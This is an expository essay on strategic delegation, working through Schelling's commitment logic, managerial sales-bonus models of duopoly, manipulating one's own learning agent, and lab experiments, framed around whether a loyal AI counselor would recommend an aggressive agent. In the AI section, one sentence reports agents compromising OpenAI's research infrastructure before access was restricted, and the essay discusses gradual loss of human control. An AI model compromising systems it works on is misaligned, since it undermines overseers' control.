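# Whether a loyal counselor would advise handing control to a more aggressive agent

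## Commitment through an agent, and the question put to the counselor

Strategic delegation means handing a decision to someone whose aims differ from one's own in order to change how rivals behave. The idea comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. Economists have applied it to company managers, negotiators and military commanders, and more recently to AI systems that act for people. The principal is the person, firm or state whose interests are at stake and who may delegate the decision. The agent is the human or AI that acts on the principal's behalf. When a family sells its house through a broker, the family is the principal and the broker is the agent.

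A principal may do better with an agent whose aims differ from its own, although the usual worry is that the agent will act on that difference at the principal's expense. For example, a family may want to sell its house and move by summer. If buyers know that the family's broker would rather leave the house empty for a year than take five percent off the price, that broker may get the family more money than one who shares its impatience.

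### Schelling's argument

The explanation goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) considered threats that the threatener would be reluctant to carry out, or would gain nothing by carrying out once they had failed. Rivals who understand this ignore the threat. If the decision instead belongs to an agent whom everyone knows to be harsh, or even irrational, the same threat becomes believable, and a rival who believes it may give way before anyone has to act on it.

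Debt collection is an everyday example. A shopkeeper can threaten to sue over an unpaid bill, but the customer can call to plead hardship or threaten to shop elsewhere, and the shopkeeper may well relent. The shopkeeper can avoid this pressure by hiring a professional collection agency, which sends demands and doesn't respond to pleas.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished two ways an agent can harden a position. The principal may give the agent instructions that nobody can change in time, and let the other side see this. For example, a buyer whose board has authorized $16,000 and will not meet again for months cannot be talked up to $17,000. Or the agent may have its own incentives. A private driver in a dispute over a car accident would often rather settle than sue, but the driver's insurance company must carry out its threats to keep its reputation in the many later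 accident disputes it will face. Strategic delegation in the full sense needs the second kind of agent, whose incentives differ from the principal's.

Schelling illustrated the point with a small numerical example. Two players, Row and Column, each have two options. Column moves first, and Row chooses after seeing Column's move. A third person, who at first has no say, also receives a payoff from each outcome.

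| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row's side plays top | Row 5, Column 3, third person 2 | Row 0, Column 2, third person 1 |
| Row's side plays bottom | Row 0, Column 4, third person 1 | Row 1, Column 5, third person 0 |

Suppose Row decides for itself. If Column plays left, Row answers with top and Column gets 3. If Column plays right, Row answers with bottom, because that gives Row 1 instead of 0, and Column gets 5. So Column plays right and Row gets 1. Row would like to threaten to answer right with top, but Column knows that Row would lose a point by doing so.

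Suppose Row irreversibly hands its move to the third person, who prefers top whatever Column does (2 rather than 1 if Column plays left, 1 rather than 0 if Column plays right). Column now gets 3 from left and 2 from right, so it plays left, and Row's payoff rises from 1 to 5. Even if the third person's 2 comes out of Row's payoff, Row keeps 3.

The gain depends on Column understanding the situation. If Column plays right anyway, out of error or defiance, the agent still plays top, and Row gets 0, or −1 after paying the agent. If this happens with probability *p*, Row's expected payoff after paying the agent is 3(1 − *p*) − *p* = 3 − 4*p*, which is higher than the safe payoff of 1 only if *p* is below one half. Schelling raised the same worry about threats in general, that anyone who makes a binding threat has to allow for the chance that the other side will not heed it.

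### The terms of the game

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. When Column plays right, Row's best reply is bottom, while the third person's is top. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which each is a best reply to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. With Row in charge, there are two equilibria, top-left and bottom-right, and Column, moving first, selects the one it prefers. Handing the move to the third person eliminates the bottom-right equilibrium, since that person would never play bottom.

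A commitment is a step that binds later behavior and that rivals can see. In Schelling's 1956 example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with an outsider, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000, so he would walk away, and he need only show the seller the bet. The weakness is that the seller can offer the outsider a small sum to release the buyer, and if the outsider accepts, the commitment ends.

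Both sides can commit themselves this way. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each able to make a final offer that binds him once he signs it. If the letters cross in the mail, each has bound himself to a price the other cannot accept, and there is no sale.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has an option that is best whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up worse off when all choose it than when none do. Suppose two firms each earn 3 if neither advertises and 1 if both do. If only one advertises, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Each firm does better by advertising whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both advertise and earn 1 instead of 3. Hiring aggressive agents, meaning agents that compete harder than their principals would because they value winning more or the costs less, may have the same structure.

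How rivals respond to extra effort matters just as much. A contest has strategic substitutes when a rival's best response to more effort is less effort. If one of two village bakers bakes more bread, the price falls and the other does best to bake less. A contest has strategic complements when the best response is more effort. If one gas station cuts its price, the station across the road does best to cut its price too. An aggressive agent would therefore lead the rival baker to bake less, but lead the rival gas station to cut its price. Economists have calculated the exact gain from using such an agent in a market of two firms, and it depends on this distinction.

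### What a loyal counselor owes the principal

Suppose the principal asks a counselor for advice before choosing an agent. A loyal counselor, human or AI, tells the principal the truth and recommends what best serves that principal alone.

To be truthful, the counselor must avoid false statements, report its beliefs with the confidence it actually has, and leave out nothing that would change the decision. If the gain from a hard-line agent depends on a guess about whether a rival will back down, the counselor must tell the principal that this is a guess.

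A loyal counselor ranks the options by the principal's own aims. It gives no separate weight to the rival's losses, the public's interests or its own advantage, so harm to others counts only when the principal cares about it or when it will come back to hurt the principal. This standard is deliberately narrower than what most people would want from a wise advisor, so that if the counselor still advises against the aggressive agent, nobody can attribute the advice to sympathy for the other side.

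Neither requirement rules out recommending an aggressive agent. A loyal counselor must share the principal's aims, but putting someone with different aims in charge may serve them. The counselor also does not need to propose a bluff. Schelling's house buyer arranges his affairs so that the inconvenient claim he makes to the seller is true.

Giving advice, appointing an agent, and giving up the power to recall that agent are three separate acts. Advice by itself binds nobody. A principal who appoints an agent but keeps the right to dismiss it gains help and can correct a bad choice. But Schelling's table shows that such an appointment has little effect on a well-informed rival. If Row could take its move back, Column would play right, expecting Row to switch to bottom, and Row would get 1 again. Giving up the power of recall produces the strategic gain and also most of the danger. A counselor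 who recommends a harder agent without saying whether the principal should be able to dismiss it has left out the most important part of the advice.

### Why the question arises for AI

A principal hiring a human agent has to choose among the temperaments it can find, but AI may loosen that limit. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) notes that people can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly. It sketches a two-stage contest in which people first select what their agents will want, and the agents then bargain over whatever there is to divide. The paper warns of a "race to the bottom" that destroys part of what the agents are bargaining over. It also stresses that developers cannot be sure what a trained system is optimizing, and it cites work that casts doubt on whether language models have stable preferences that anyone can steer. A principal who asks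 for an agent slightly tougher than itself may therefore get one with different preferences from those it intended.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument that competition will push people to hand decisions to AI whether or not they are trying to impress a rival. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human labor and cooperation, and AI that does the same work better removes that need. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would then fall behind companies that cede control, and people who accept the change would eventually replace those who resist it. Gradual disempowerment is the resulting loss of human influence through many separate decisions, each sensible for whoever makes it, without anyone having to seize power.

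On this account, an intent-aligned AI, one that tries to do what its principal wants, can still take part in the process that leads to this outcome. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that methods for aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient" to prevent it. Researchers disagree over whether honest advice from such systems would be enough to stop the process. If a loyal counselor would recommend the handover, good advice could even speed it up.

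Kulveit and colleagues describe a different motive from Schelling's. Their firms delegate because AI decides faster and better, while Schelling's principal delegates because of how the rival will react. The gain from faster and better decisions exists even if no rival learns of the agent, and a principal can often keep much of it while retaining the right to step in. The gain from the rival's reaction disappears once the rival expects the principal to step in. The two motives may mix in practice, so a counselor has to ask how much of the promised benefit comes from each.

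AI companies' own research offers a current example of such a handover. By mid-August 2026, the research organization at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, human work had made up the larger total. In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so the rise may reflect a better choice of tasks as well as better agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates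 Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models. The Rundown AI also reported an estimate by Anthropic, a competitor, that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad prompt under human supervision.

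Here OpenAI has appointed agents but kept the power to recall them. It stated in September that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It had used that power in July, when it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, shut down the service on which training ran, and restored it with tighter restrictions. Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI chose its agents because they were more aggressive than itself, or to make competitors back off. The pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe is easier to recognize. In the same days that OpenAI reported that AI was accelerating its work, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

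A right of recall can also weaken while formally remaining in place. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher in OpenAI's November survey would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents, which gives some idea of how much a team would lose by switching them off. Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argued that long use of such systems also wears down the skills people need to oversee them. A principal could then lose the practical ability to take back a decision without ever choosing to give up that ability.

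Before recommending an aggressive agent, the counselor has to work out what the principal would gain, whether that gain outweighs the harm from losing control, and whether rivals would back down or respond aggressively themselves. It must also check that rivals can see the agent and that the commitment will hold. Rivals may have equally loyal counselors, so it must consider what happens if every side gets the same advice. It must also consider whether a different recommendation would serve the principal better.

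## Working out the advice in a market of two firms

A counselor who wants to calculate the gain from an aggressive agent can start with a market of two firms. Each firm's owner, the principal, can run it herself or hire a manager as her agent. Three papers show that an owner who cares only about profit can do best with a manager who also cares about something else: John Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), and Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987). Vickers's version is the simplest, and Lambertini and Trombetta's *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude* (1998) restates it using little more than school algebra.

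### The market and the manager's pay

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each chooses its output without seeing the other's choice, and the price is 60 minus their total output. Production costs nothing, so a firm's profit is the price times its own output. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838.

An owner who hires a manager pays him a fixed salary plus a small share of a sum, which is the firm's profit plus a bonus of *k* for every unit sold. The size of the share doesn't affect the manager's decisions, since the output that maximizes the sum also maximizes one percent of it. The owner can adjust the salary until the manager's total pay matches what he could earn elsewhere. A manager with *k* = 0 produces exactly what the owner would, but one with a positive *k* will sell some units that reduce the firm's profit, because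 the bonus makes up for the loss.

Write *q*₁ and *q*₂ for the two outputs. Manager 1 wants to make (60 − *q*₁ − *q*₂ + *k*₁) × *q*₁ as large as possible. Raising output slightly changes this amount at the rate 60 + *k*₁ − 2*q*₁ − *q*₂, and the best output is the one at which the rate is zero:

*q*₁ = (60 + *k*₁ − *q*₂) / 2

This is manager 1's best reply to any output of firm 2. For every extra unit that firm 2 makes, he makes half a unit less, so outputs are strategic substitutes. Manager 2 has the same formula with the two firms exchanged. Solving both together gives the equilibrium:

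*q*₁ = (60 + 2*k*₁ − *k*₂) / 3 and *q*₂ = (60 + 2*k*₂ − *k*₁) / 3

Adding 3 to manager 1's bonus therefore raises his own output by 2 and lowers his rival's by 1. Total output rises by 1 and the price falls by 1. If neither manager has a bonus, each firm sells 20 units at a price of 20 and earns 400.

### A bonus on one side only

The owners set the bonuses first, and both managers know both bonuses when they choose their outputs. Owner 1 can use the equilibrium formulas to predict her profit:

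profit₁ = (60 + 2*k*₁ − *k*₂) × (60 − *k*₁ − *k*₂) / 9

For a given bonus *k*₂ at firm 2, owner 1 earns the most when *k*₁ = (60 − *k*₂) / 4. If firm 2 pays no bonus, her best choice is 15. Her firm then sells 30 units and firm 2 sells 15, at a price of 15. She earns 450, which is 50 more than before, and owner 2 earns 225.

Owner 1 gains from the bonus only because firm 2 cuts its output. If firm 1 went from 20 units to 30 while firm 2 stayed at 20, the price would fall to 10 and firm 1 would earn 300, which is 100 less than before. But firm 2's manager responds to the lower price by cutting his output to 15. This raises the price to 15 and adds 150 to firm 1's profit, so owner 1 has a net gain of 50. If firm 2 would produce 20 units whatever happened, the best bonus would be zero.

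She could not get the same result by running the firm herself and announcing an output of 30. If firm 2 believed her and produced 15, her own best reply would be 22.5 units, which would earn her about 506 instead of 450. Firm 2 can do this calculation too, so it would not believe her. A manager with a bonus of 15 would produce 30, because that is his best reply to 15 units. This is Schelling's argument about harsh agents applied to a market, with the sales bonus in place of a harsh temperament.

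Owner 1 would reach the same outcome if she could produce first and leave firm 2 to respond. Economists call a firm in that position a Stackelberg leader. Scrimitore (2010), in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly*, credits the equivalence to Vickers and shows that it holds only if a single firm uses the device.

An agent can be too aggressive. With a bonus of 30, twice the most profitable one, firm 1 would sell 40 units at a price of 10 and earn 400, the same as with no bonus. With a bonus above 30, the owner would earn more by running the firm herself. The counselor therefore has to recommend a specific level of aggression and know whether the owner can get an agent with that level.

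### When both owners receive the same advice

Owner 2 may have an equally loyal counselor who can do the same algebra. Each owner's best bonus is 60 minus the other's bonus, all divided by 4, and both bonuses meet this condition only when each is 12. Each firm then sells 24 units at a price of 12 and earns 288.

If each owner chooses only between no bonus and a bonus of 12, the profits are as follows, with firm 1's profit first.

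| | Firm 2 pays no bonus | Firm 2 pays a bonus of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 pays no bonus | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| Firm 1 pays a bonus of 12 | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

If owner 2 pays no bonus, owner 1 earns 448 with the aggressive manager and 400 without him. If owner 2 pays the bonus, owner 1 earns 288 with the aggressive manager and 256 without him. The aggressive manager is the better choice either way, and the same holds for owner 2, so both hire one and each earns 112 less than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The conclusion does not depend on guessing the rival's exact bonus. A bonus of 12 beats no bonus as long as the rival's is below 36, and no profit-seeking owner would set one above 15 against a rival whose bonus is zero or more.

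Even a farsighted counselor who notices the trap would recommend the bonus to owner 1. The counselor can predict with certainty that owner 2 will hear the same recommendation, and the best reply to a bonus of 12 is a bonus of 12. If owner 1 visibly offered no bonus, aggression would become more profitable for owner 2, who would raise her own bonus from 12 to 15, and owner 1 would earn 225.

Foresight changes the size of the bonus a counselor recommends but does not lead the counselor to advise against one. A counselor who expects no bonus at firm 2 recommends 15. One who expects firm 2's counselor to reason the same way, and so to recommend 15, recommends 11.25. One who expects firm 2's counselor to recommend 11.25 recommends about 12.2, and further rounds of this reasoning bring the figure closer to 12. If both counselors stopped at the first step, both owners would pay 15 and earn 250 each,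 so it is worth taking the rival's counselor into account.

The bonus raises the owner's earnings from 400 to 448 only if owner 2 does nothing. If owner 2 is equally well advised and also offers a bonus, the owner earns 288 with her own bonus and 256 without it. An honest counselor would therefore tell her, before she decides, that she will probably end up poorer than she is today. When both owners offer bonuses, buyers pay 12 instead of 20 for each unit. In this example the buyers gain more than the owners lose, but a counselor loyal to one owner gives that no weight.

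### Where the advice can change

The calculation assumes that a manager costs no more than the owner's own time. Suppose instead that hiring one costs a fixed extra amount, and that each owner sets her bonus after learning whether the other has hired. Before that cost, hiring alone raises an owner's profit from 400 to 450, and hiring when the rival also hires raises it from 225 to 288. If the extra cost is below 50, both owners still hire. Between 50 and 63, each should hire only if she expects the other to, and above 63 neither should. A hiring cost can also lead firms that differ in efficiency to choose differently. In a case from Kaushik Basu's *Stackelberg Equilibrium in Oligopoly* (1995), as summarized by Scrimitore, only the more efficient firm hires a manager, and it becomes the leader.

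The owners also meet only once. If they face the same choice every year, each can refrain from hiring until the other hires, and then hire every year after that. An owner who hires first gains 50 that year and loses 112 in every later year. Lambertini and Trombetta calculated that restraint can last if both owners value next year's money at no less than 25/81 of this year's, or about 31 cents on the dollar. That threshold is not demanding, but each owner must also notice when the other has hired and expect the contest to continue.

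The owner in Vickers's model makes her manager a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let the two bargain over the size of the bonus, and the manager wants a larger one than the owner does. Hiring a manager is then no longer always the owner's best choice. Depending on managers' bargaining power and how similar the two products are, the only equilibrium may be one in which both owners forgo the bonus, and they can both be better off as a result. The advice to hand over control is therefore less attractive when the agent can push for more aggression than the principal ordered, even before any rival responds.

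Inequality between the firms can instead turn the trap into a gain for the stronger one. Buchen, Hartmann and Palermo (2021), in *Our product is unique*, considered two firms whose products differ somewhat, with customers willing to pay more for one of them. The owners influence output by hiring managers who believe the product has less competition than it really has. Like a bonus, this belief leads a manager to produce more than an unbiased one would. If the products are close substitutes and one is sufficiently better, its owner earns more when both firms hire biased managers than when neither does. For example, suppose one product is worth 10 percent more to its first customers, and each unit a rival sells lowers a firm's price nine-tenths as much as one of the firm's own units does. By Buchen and colleagues' formulas, the better firm then earns about 5 percent more profit than it would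 without delegation, and the other firm about a third less. In this case, the stronger firm's counselor could recommend a biased manager without warning of a prisoner's dilemma.

### What the three founding papers added

In Vickers's model, a firm pays its manager for the number of units sold. He showed that hiring such a manager is the better choice whatever the rival does, and that if only one firm does so, it becomes a Stackelberg leader. Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, instead based pay on revenue, a form more familiar from real contracts. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1984) circulated as a discussion paper before Vickers's article appeared.

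A bonus on revenue has an effect only if production is costly, because without costs revenue equals profit. Suppose the price is 90 minus total output and each unit costs 30 to make. The margin on each unit is then the same as in the example without costs. If an owner bases her manager's pay 60 percent on profit and 40 percent on revenue, he counts only 18 of the 30 in costs, so he produces as much as a manager who counts all 30 but gets a bonus of 12 per unit sold. Lambertini and Trombetta show that the two kinds of contract are equivalent in general, so a counselor who can recommend one can recommend the other.

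Fershtman and Judd also gave the outcome its lasting name, "incentive equilibrium", meaning an equilibrium between the owners' contracts (Ritz, 2005, *Strategic incentives for market share*). They found that when owners write contracts before they know their production costs, the uncertainty brings managers' incentives closer to plain profit, while a correlation between the two firms' costs pushes them further away. They also pointed out that the manager might propose the contract, with shareholders choosing among competing proposals. In the model this makes no difference to the outcome, so an aggressive candidate can honestly tell a profit-seeking owner that she should hire him for his aggression.

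Sklivas found that when firms choose quantities, hiring managers brings the market closer to perfect competition, in which the price falls to the cost of production. In the example without costs, the two firms sell a total of 40 units when their owners run them and 48 when managers do, compared with 60 under perfect competition. Like Fershtman and Judd, Sklivas found that the advice reverses when firms compete on price.

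Companies do write contracts of roughly this kind. Ritz read large American companies' reports on executive pay and found that General Motors, Ford and the bank Morgan Stanley all considered market share as well as profit when setting it. The General Motors committee reported that management itself had recommended "very aggressive performance targets" for 2003. Ritz calls this evidence suggestive but selective. It shows that boards reward size as well as profit, but they could do so for reasons unrelated to rivals, and it doesn't show whether any rival cut its output as a result.

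Ritz also calculated what happens when owners pay for market share instead of units sold. The owners still face a prisoner's dilemma, but a milder one. In the example without costs, Ritz's conditions give each owner about 315, compared with 288 under sales bonuses and 400 without bonuses. A manager who cares about his share cuts output less when his rival expands, so the rival's owner gains less from pushing him to cut back. Both owners can therefore benefit from having agents who are harder to push back, although both would still prefer to have no such agents.

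### Owners who misinform their own software

The same result appears when the agents are learning programs designed to do exactly what their users tell them. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) imagines two firms that each let such a program decide how much to produce. The user enters the firm's production cost, and the program then adjusts the firm's output over many rounds based on what both firms have done so far.

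The programs minimize regret. A program's regret is how much more it would have earned over all the rounds by sticking to the single best output. Each program adjusts its choices so that its average regret shrinks toward zero. It does not punish or reward the other program, or work out what the other program is doing. In this kind of market, the average behavior of any two such programs settles at the Cournot equilibrium for the costs their users entered.

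A user can earn more by entering a false cost, even though the program then optimizes for the wrong goal. In Kolumbus and Nisan's example, the price is 1 minus total output and each unit costs 1/2. If both users enter 1/2, each firm produces 1/6 and earns 1/36. If only one user enters 3/8 instead, that user's profit rises to 1/32, because the program produces more when it optimizes for a lower cost, and the other program learns to produce less. If both users choose their entries freely, both enter 2/5, each firm produces 1/5, and each earns only 1/50.

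This is the same market as the one with the sales bonuses, on a smaller scale. Understating the cost by 1/8 is equivalent to a bonus of 15, and understating it by 1/10 to a bonus of 12. Multiplying the profits by 14,400 turns 1/36, 1/32 and 1/50 into 400, 450 and 288. The user doesn't need to find an inherently aggressive program, since one wrong cost entry is enough. The entry doesn't have to be disclosed to the other program, because that program responds to the output it faces in each round.

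Kolumbus and Nisan extended the example to other two-firm markets in which price falls in a straight line as output rises and each unit costs the same to make. They proved that total output in the equilibrium among users is never lower than when both users tell the truth, so the price is never higher. If both firms still produce, neither earns more than it would with truthful entries, but if one stops producing, the other earns at least as much as it would with truthful entries.

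A firm with much lower costs can thus drive its rival out of production. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and the firms' costs are 20 and 50 per unit. With truthful entries, the first firm produces about 37 units and earns about 1,344, while the second produces about 7 and earns about 44. In the users' equilibrium, the first user enters a cost of zero. Its program produces 50 units, which lowers the price to 50, so the second firm has nothing to gain by producing. The first firm now earns 1,500. A loyal counselor to that firm would recommend the false entry and expect the principal to be better off even after the rival's best response.

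The mutual loss also depends on the kind of contest. In games that resemble matching pennies, where each player wants the outcomes that the other wants to avoid, Kolumbus and Nisan found that a user can still gain by being the only one to misinform their program. But when both users misinform their programs as well as they can, each gets the same payoff as if both had told the truth.

Truthful instructions are stable if neither user can gain by being the only one to lie. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that in their two-firm market this happens in only two situations. In the first, at least one firm would produce nothing even with truthful entries, so the other has no active rival whose output it could reduce by lying. In the second, both firms have production costs of zero. Users cannot enter negative costs, so a firm with zero costs cannot understate them. A sales bonus has no such limit, so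 both owners in the example without costs can still gain from one.

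## Finding out whether rivals give way or answer in kind

In the two-firm market, the sales bonus was profitable only because the rival's manager cut his output. Before recommending an aggressive agent for any other contest, a counselor has to find out whether the rival would also give way. A short calculation shows why the advice depends on this, and laboratory experiments show how often people react as the calculation assumes.

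### The sign rule

Write *x*₁ for how hard the principal's side competes, *x*₂ for how hard the rival competes, and π₁ for the principal's payoff, which depends on both. The rival sees what kind of agent it faces and responds. If the principal switches to a slightly harder agent, *x*₁ rises a little and her payoff changes at the rate

∂π₁/∂*x*₁ + (∂π₁/∂*x*₂) × *R*′

Here ∂π₁/∂*x*₁ is the change in her payoff per unit of her own side's effort, with the rival's effort held fixed, and ∂π₁/∂*x*₂ is the change per unit of the rival's effort. *R*′ is the rival's reaction, the change in the rival's effort per unit increase in *x*₁.

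A principal who already plays her best reply gains nothing from slightly more or less effort if the rival's action stays fixed, so ∂π₁/∂*x*₁ is zero. The gain from a slightly more aggressive agent is therefore the effect of the rival's action on the principal's payoff, multiplied by the rival's reaction to the principal's action.

In a contest, the rival's effort hurts the principal. With strategic substitutes, the rival reacts to a more aggressive agent by competing less, so the principal gains from an agent who competes harder than she would herself. With strategic complements, the rival reacts to aggression by competing harder, so she gains from an agent who competes less hard than she would. If the rival does not react, she does best with an agent like herself.

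In the market where the price is 60 minus total output, if firm 1 sells one unit more than its usual 20 and firm 2 keeps its output unchanged, firm 1 loses only 1, because profit hardly changes near its peak. Firm 2 then cuts its output by half a unit, which raises firm 1's profit by 10.5. A counselor can use the sign rule to work out in which direction the agent should differ from the principal, but not by how much.

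### Rivals who follow a price

Price competition is the standard case of strategic complements. Suppose two gas stations have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 8 minus its own price plus 0.8 times the other's price. A station's most profitable price is then 4 plus 0.4 times the other's price. If the owners run the stations themselves, both charge 6.67 and earn 44.4.

If an owner here hires an aggressive manager who cuts the price by 1, her profit falls by about 1 before the other station responds. The other station then cuts its own price by 0.4, which costs her another 1.8. She does better with a gentle manager. The most profitable one charges 8.24, the other station raises its price to 7.29, and she earns 46.1. The rival gains more than she does, with its profit rising to 53.2, but a loyal counselor still recommends the gentle manager.

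If each owner hires the gentle manager who is best given the other's choice, both stations charge 12 and earn 67.2. Giving both owners the same advice now makes both richer, at drivers' expense. Sklivas likewise found that delegation moves price competition toward collusion. Fershtman and Judd found that owners in such a market pay managers less for an extra sale than the sale adds to profit.

Even with the same customers, whether owners do better to hire aggressive or gentle managers depends on how the firms compete. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, considered owners who can make a manager's pay depend on both firms' profits. If the two stations chose quantities instead of prices, their owners would each earn 73.5 without managers. If they could hire managers, both would choose aggressive ones, and the price would be 12 and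 profits 67.2, the same as with gentle managers who set prices. Miller and Pazgal proved that the outcomes coincide whenever demand is linear and each unit costs the same to make, and extended the result to more general markets in which owners have enough control over their managers' behavior.

They also found that an owner's best contract depends on whether the rival sets a price or a quantity, not on which of these her own manager sets. If she undercuts a rival that has fixed its price, the rival loses sales. A rival that has fixed its output instead lowers its price until it sells everything it has produced. To give the right advice, the counselor therefore needs to know how the rival competes as well as how the principal's own business works.

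### The best weight on one's own payoff

Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, put both kinds of contest into a single model, which they then tested. Each principal earns

π₁ = *ax*₁ − *bx*₁² + *cx*₁*x*₂

and the rival's payoff has the same form with the two sides exchanged. A positive *c* makes the contest one of strategic complements, and a negative *c* makes it one of strategic substitutes. Each principal gives her agent a weight λ on her own payoff and 1 − λ on the rival's. An agent with λ = 1 wants what she wants. An agent with a higher weight is aggressive, because it counts the rival's gains as losses, and one with a lower weight is gentle.

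Agent 1 stops adjusting *x*₁ where *a* − 2*bx*₁ + *cx*₂/λ₁ = 0. Agent 2 has the same kind of rule, so it changes *x*₂ by *c*/(2*b*λ₂) for each unit of *x*₁. Principal 1 takes that reaction into account, and wants her agent to stop where

*a* − 2*bx*₁ + *cx*₂ + *cx*₁ × *c*/(2*b*λ₂) = 0

The last term is the product in the sign rule. For the agent to stop at the point the principal wants, *cx*₂/λ₁ must equal the last two terms together. In equilibrium both sides choose the same weight and the same action, and the condition reduces to

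λ = 1 − *c*/2*b*

The fraction *c*/2*b* is the reaction of a rival whose agent wants what its principal wants. A rival who would retreat by 0.4 for each unit calls for an agent with a weight of 1.4, who would give up as much as 29 cents of its principal's money to cost the rival a dollar. A rival who would follow by 0.4 calls for an agent with a weight of 0.6, who would give up as much as 67 cents to hand the rival a dollar.

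### What principals chose, and what they should have chosen

Potters and Yang ran this contest at Tilburg University with 180 participants, in five sessions with strategic complements and five with strategic substitutes. The complements sessions used the payoffs from the two gas stations, and the substitutes sessions used the payoffs from the same market when the firms choose quantities instead of prices. The instructions used neutral words such as "weight" and "input". Each principal picked a weight between 0 and 2 and kept it for three rounds. Each principal and agent faced a randomly drawn rival pair in every round, and all four players saw both weights before the agents acted.

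| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the model predicts | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average weight principals chose | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Best weight given how agents actually behaved | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Principal's predicted payoff without delegation | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Principal's predicted payoff with delegation | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Principal's actual average payoff | 64.5 | 44.6 |

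Under substitutes, the average weight almost matched the prediction. Under complements, principals picked aggressive agents, although the sign rule predicted gentle ones. They chose a weight above 1 about 60 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent under substitutes, and did not move toward 0.6 as they gained experience. The rule did correctly predict which contest would produce the more aggressive agents.

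Potters and Yang attribute the failure to the agents' behavior. Under complements, agents chose an average input of 7.3, above the 6.6 implied by the weights they had received. A higher input in this contest benefits the other side, just as a higher price at one gas station benefits its competitor, so the agents were already cooperating without being told to, as participants in earlier price-setting experiments had. They also reacted less strongly to the rival's weight than the model assumes, which left less to gain from influencing the other side. When Potters and Yang recalculated the equilibrium using estimates of how agents responded to both weights, the best weight under complements rose from 0.6 to 1.10. A slightly aggressive agent therefore made sense as a way to offset the agents' tendency to cooperate too much.

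The 40 cases where both principals under complements chose a weight of exactly 1 give this explanation some support. Agents in those cases chose 7.8 on average, against a prediction of 6.7, but the cases came from only three sessions, too few for a statistical test. The agents' cooperation also declined over the rounds, so a principal who expected a long contest would have had less to correct. Since principals went beyond even the recalculated weight, some may simply have liked the idea of an agent that cares a lot about their earnings.

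Under substitutes, principals' average weight nearly matched the textbook level, but the most common choice was 2, the most aggressive weight available, and session averages ranged from 1.14 to 1.52. More importantly, rivals' agents barely gave way. When one principal raised her weight by 1, the other side's agent lowered its input by about 0.11, while the model's formula implies a reduction of about 0.37 at the average weight principals chose. Because rivals gave way so little, the best weight was only 1.16, and a loyal counselor would have recommended less aggression than principals chose on average.

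### Rivals who punish

The aggressive agent had done much worse in an earlier experiment. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) had 72 students in Berlin play in the market where the price is 60 minus total output. Every year for 15 years, each owner chose whether to pay her manager on profit alone or add a sales bonus of 12. Both managers saw both contracts and then chose to sell 16, 20, 24 or 28 units. In theory, the bonus is the better choice whatever the other owner does.

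Owners rarely chose it. Huck and colleagues tried three versions of the market, varying whether the same firms stayed together and how often managers chose their output each year.

| | Share of contracts with a bonus | Average sales per manager when neither has a bonus | Sales of a manager without a bonus when the rival has one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100% | 20 | 16 |
| Same rival throughout, four choices a year | 17.8% | 18.7 | 23.0 |
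| New rival each year, four choices a year | 16.1% | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| New rival each year, one choice a year | 26.7% | 21.1 | 20.6 |

In theory, managers without a bonus should have sold four fewer units when they faced a rival who had one. They sold half a unit less in the market with a new rival and a single choice each year, and they sold more in the other two markets. Managers with a bonus sold between 23.9 and 26.3 units instead of the predicted 28. Where the same firms stayed together, an owner who was the only one to pay a bonus earned an average of 293 instead of the predicted 448, while her rival earned 272. Given how managers behaved, an owner did better with the plain contract in all three markets, whatever the other owner did.

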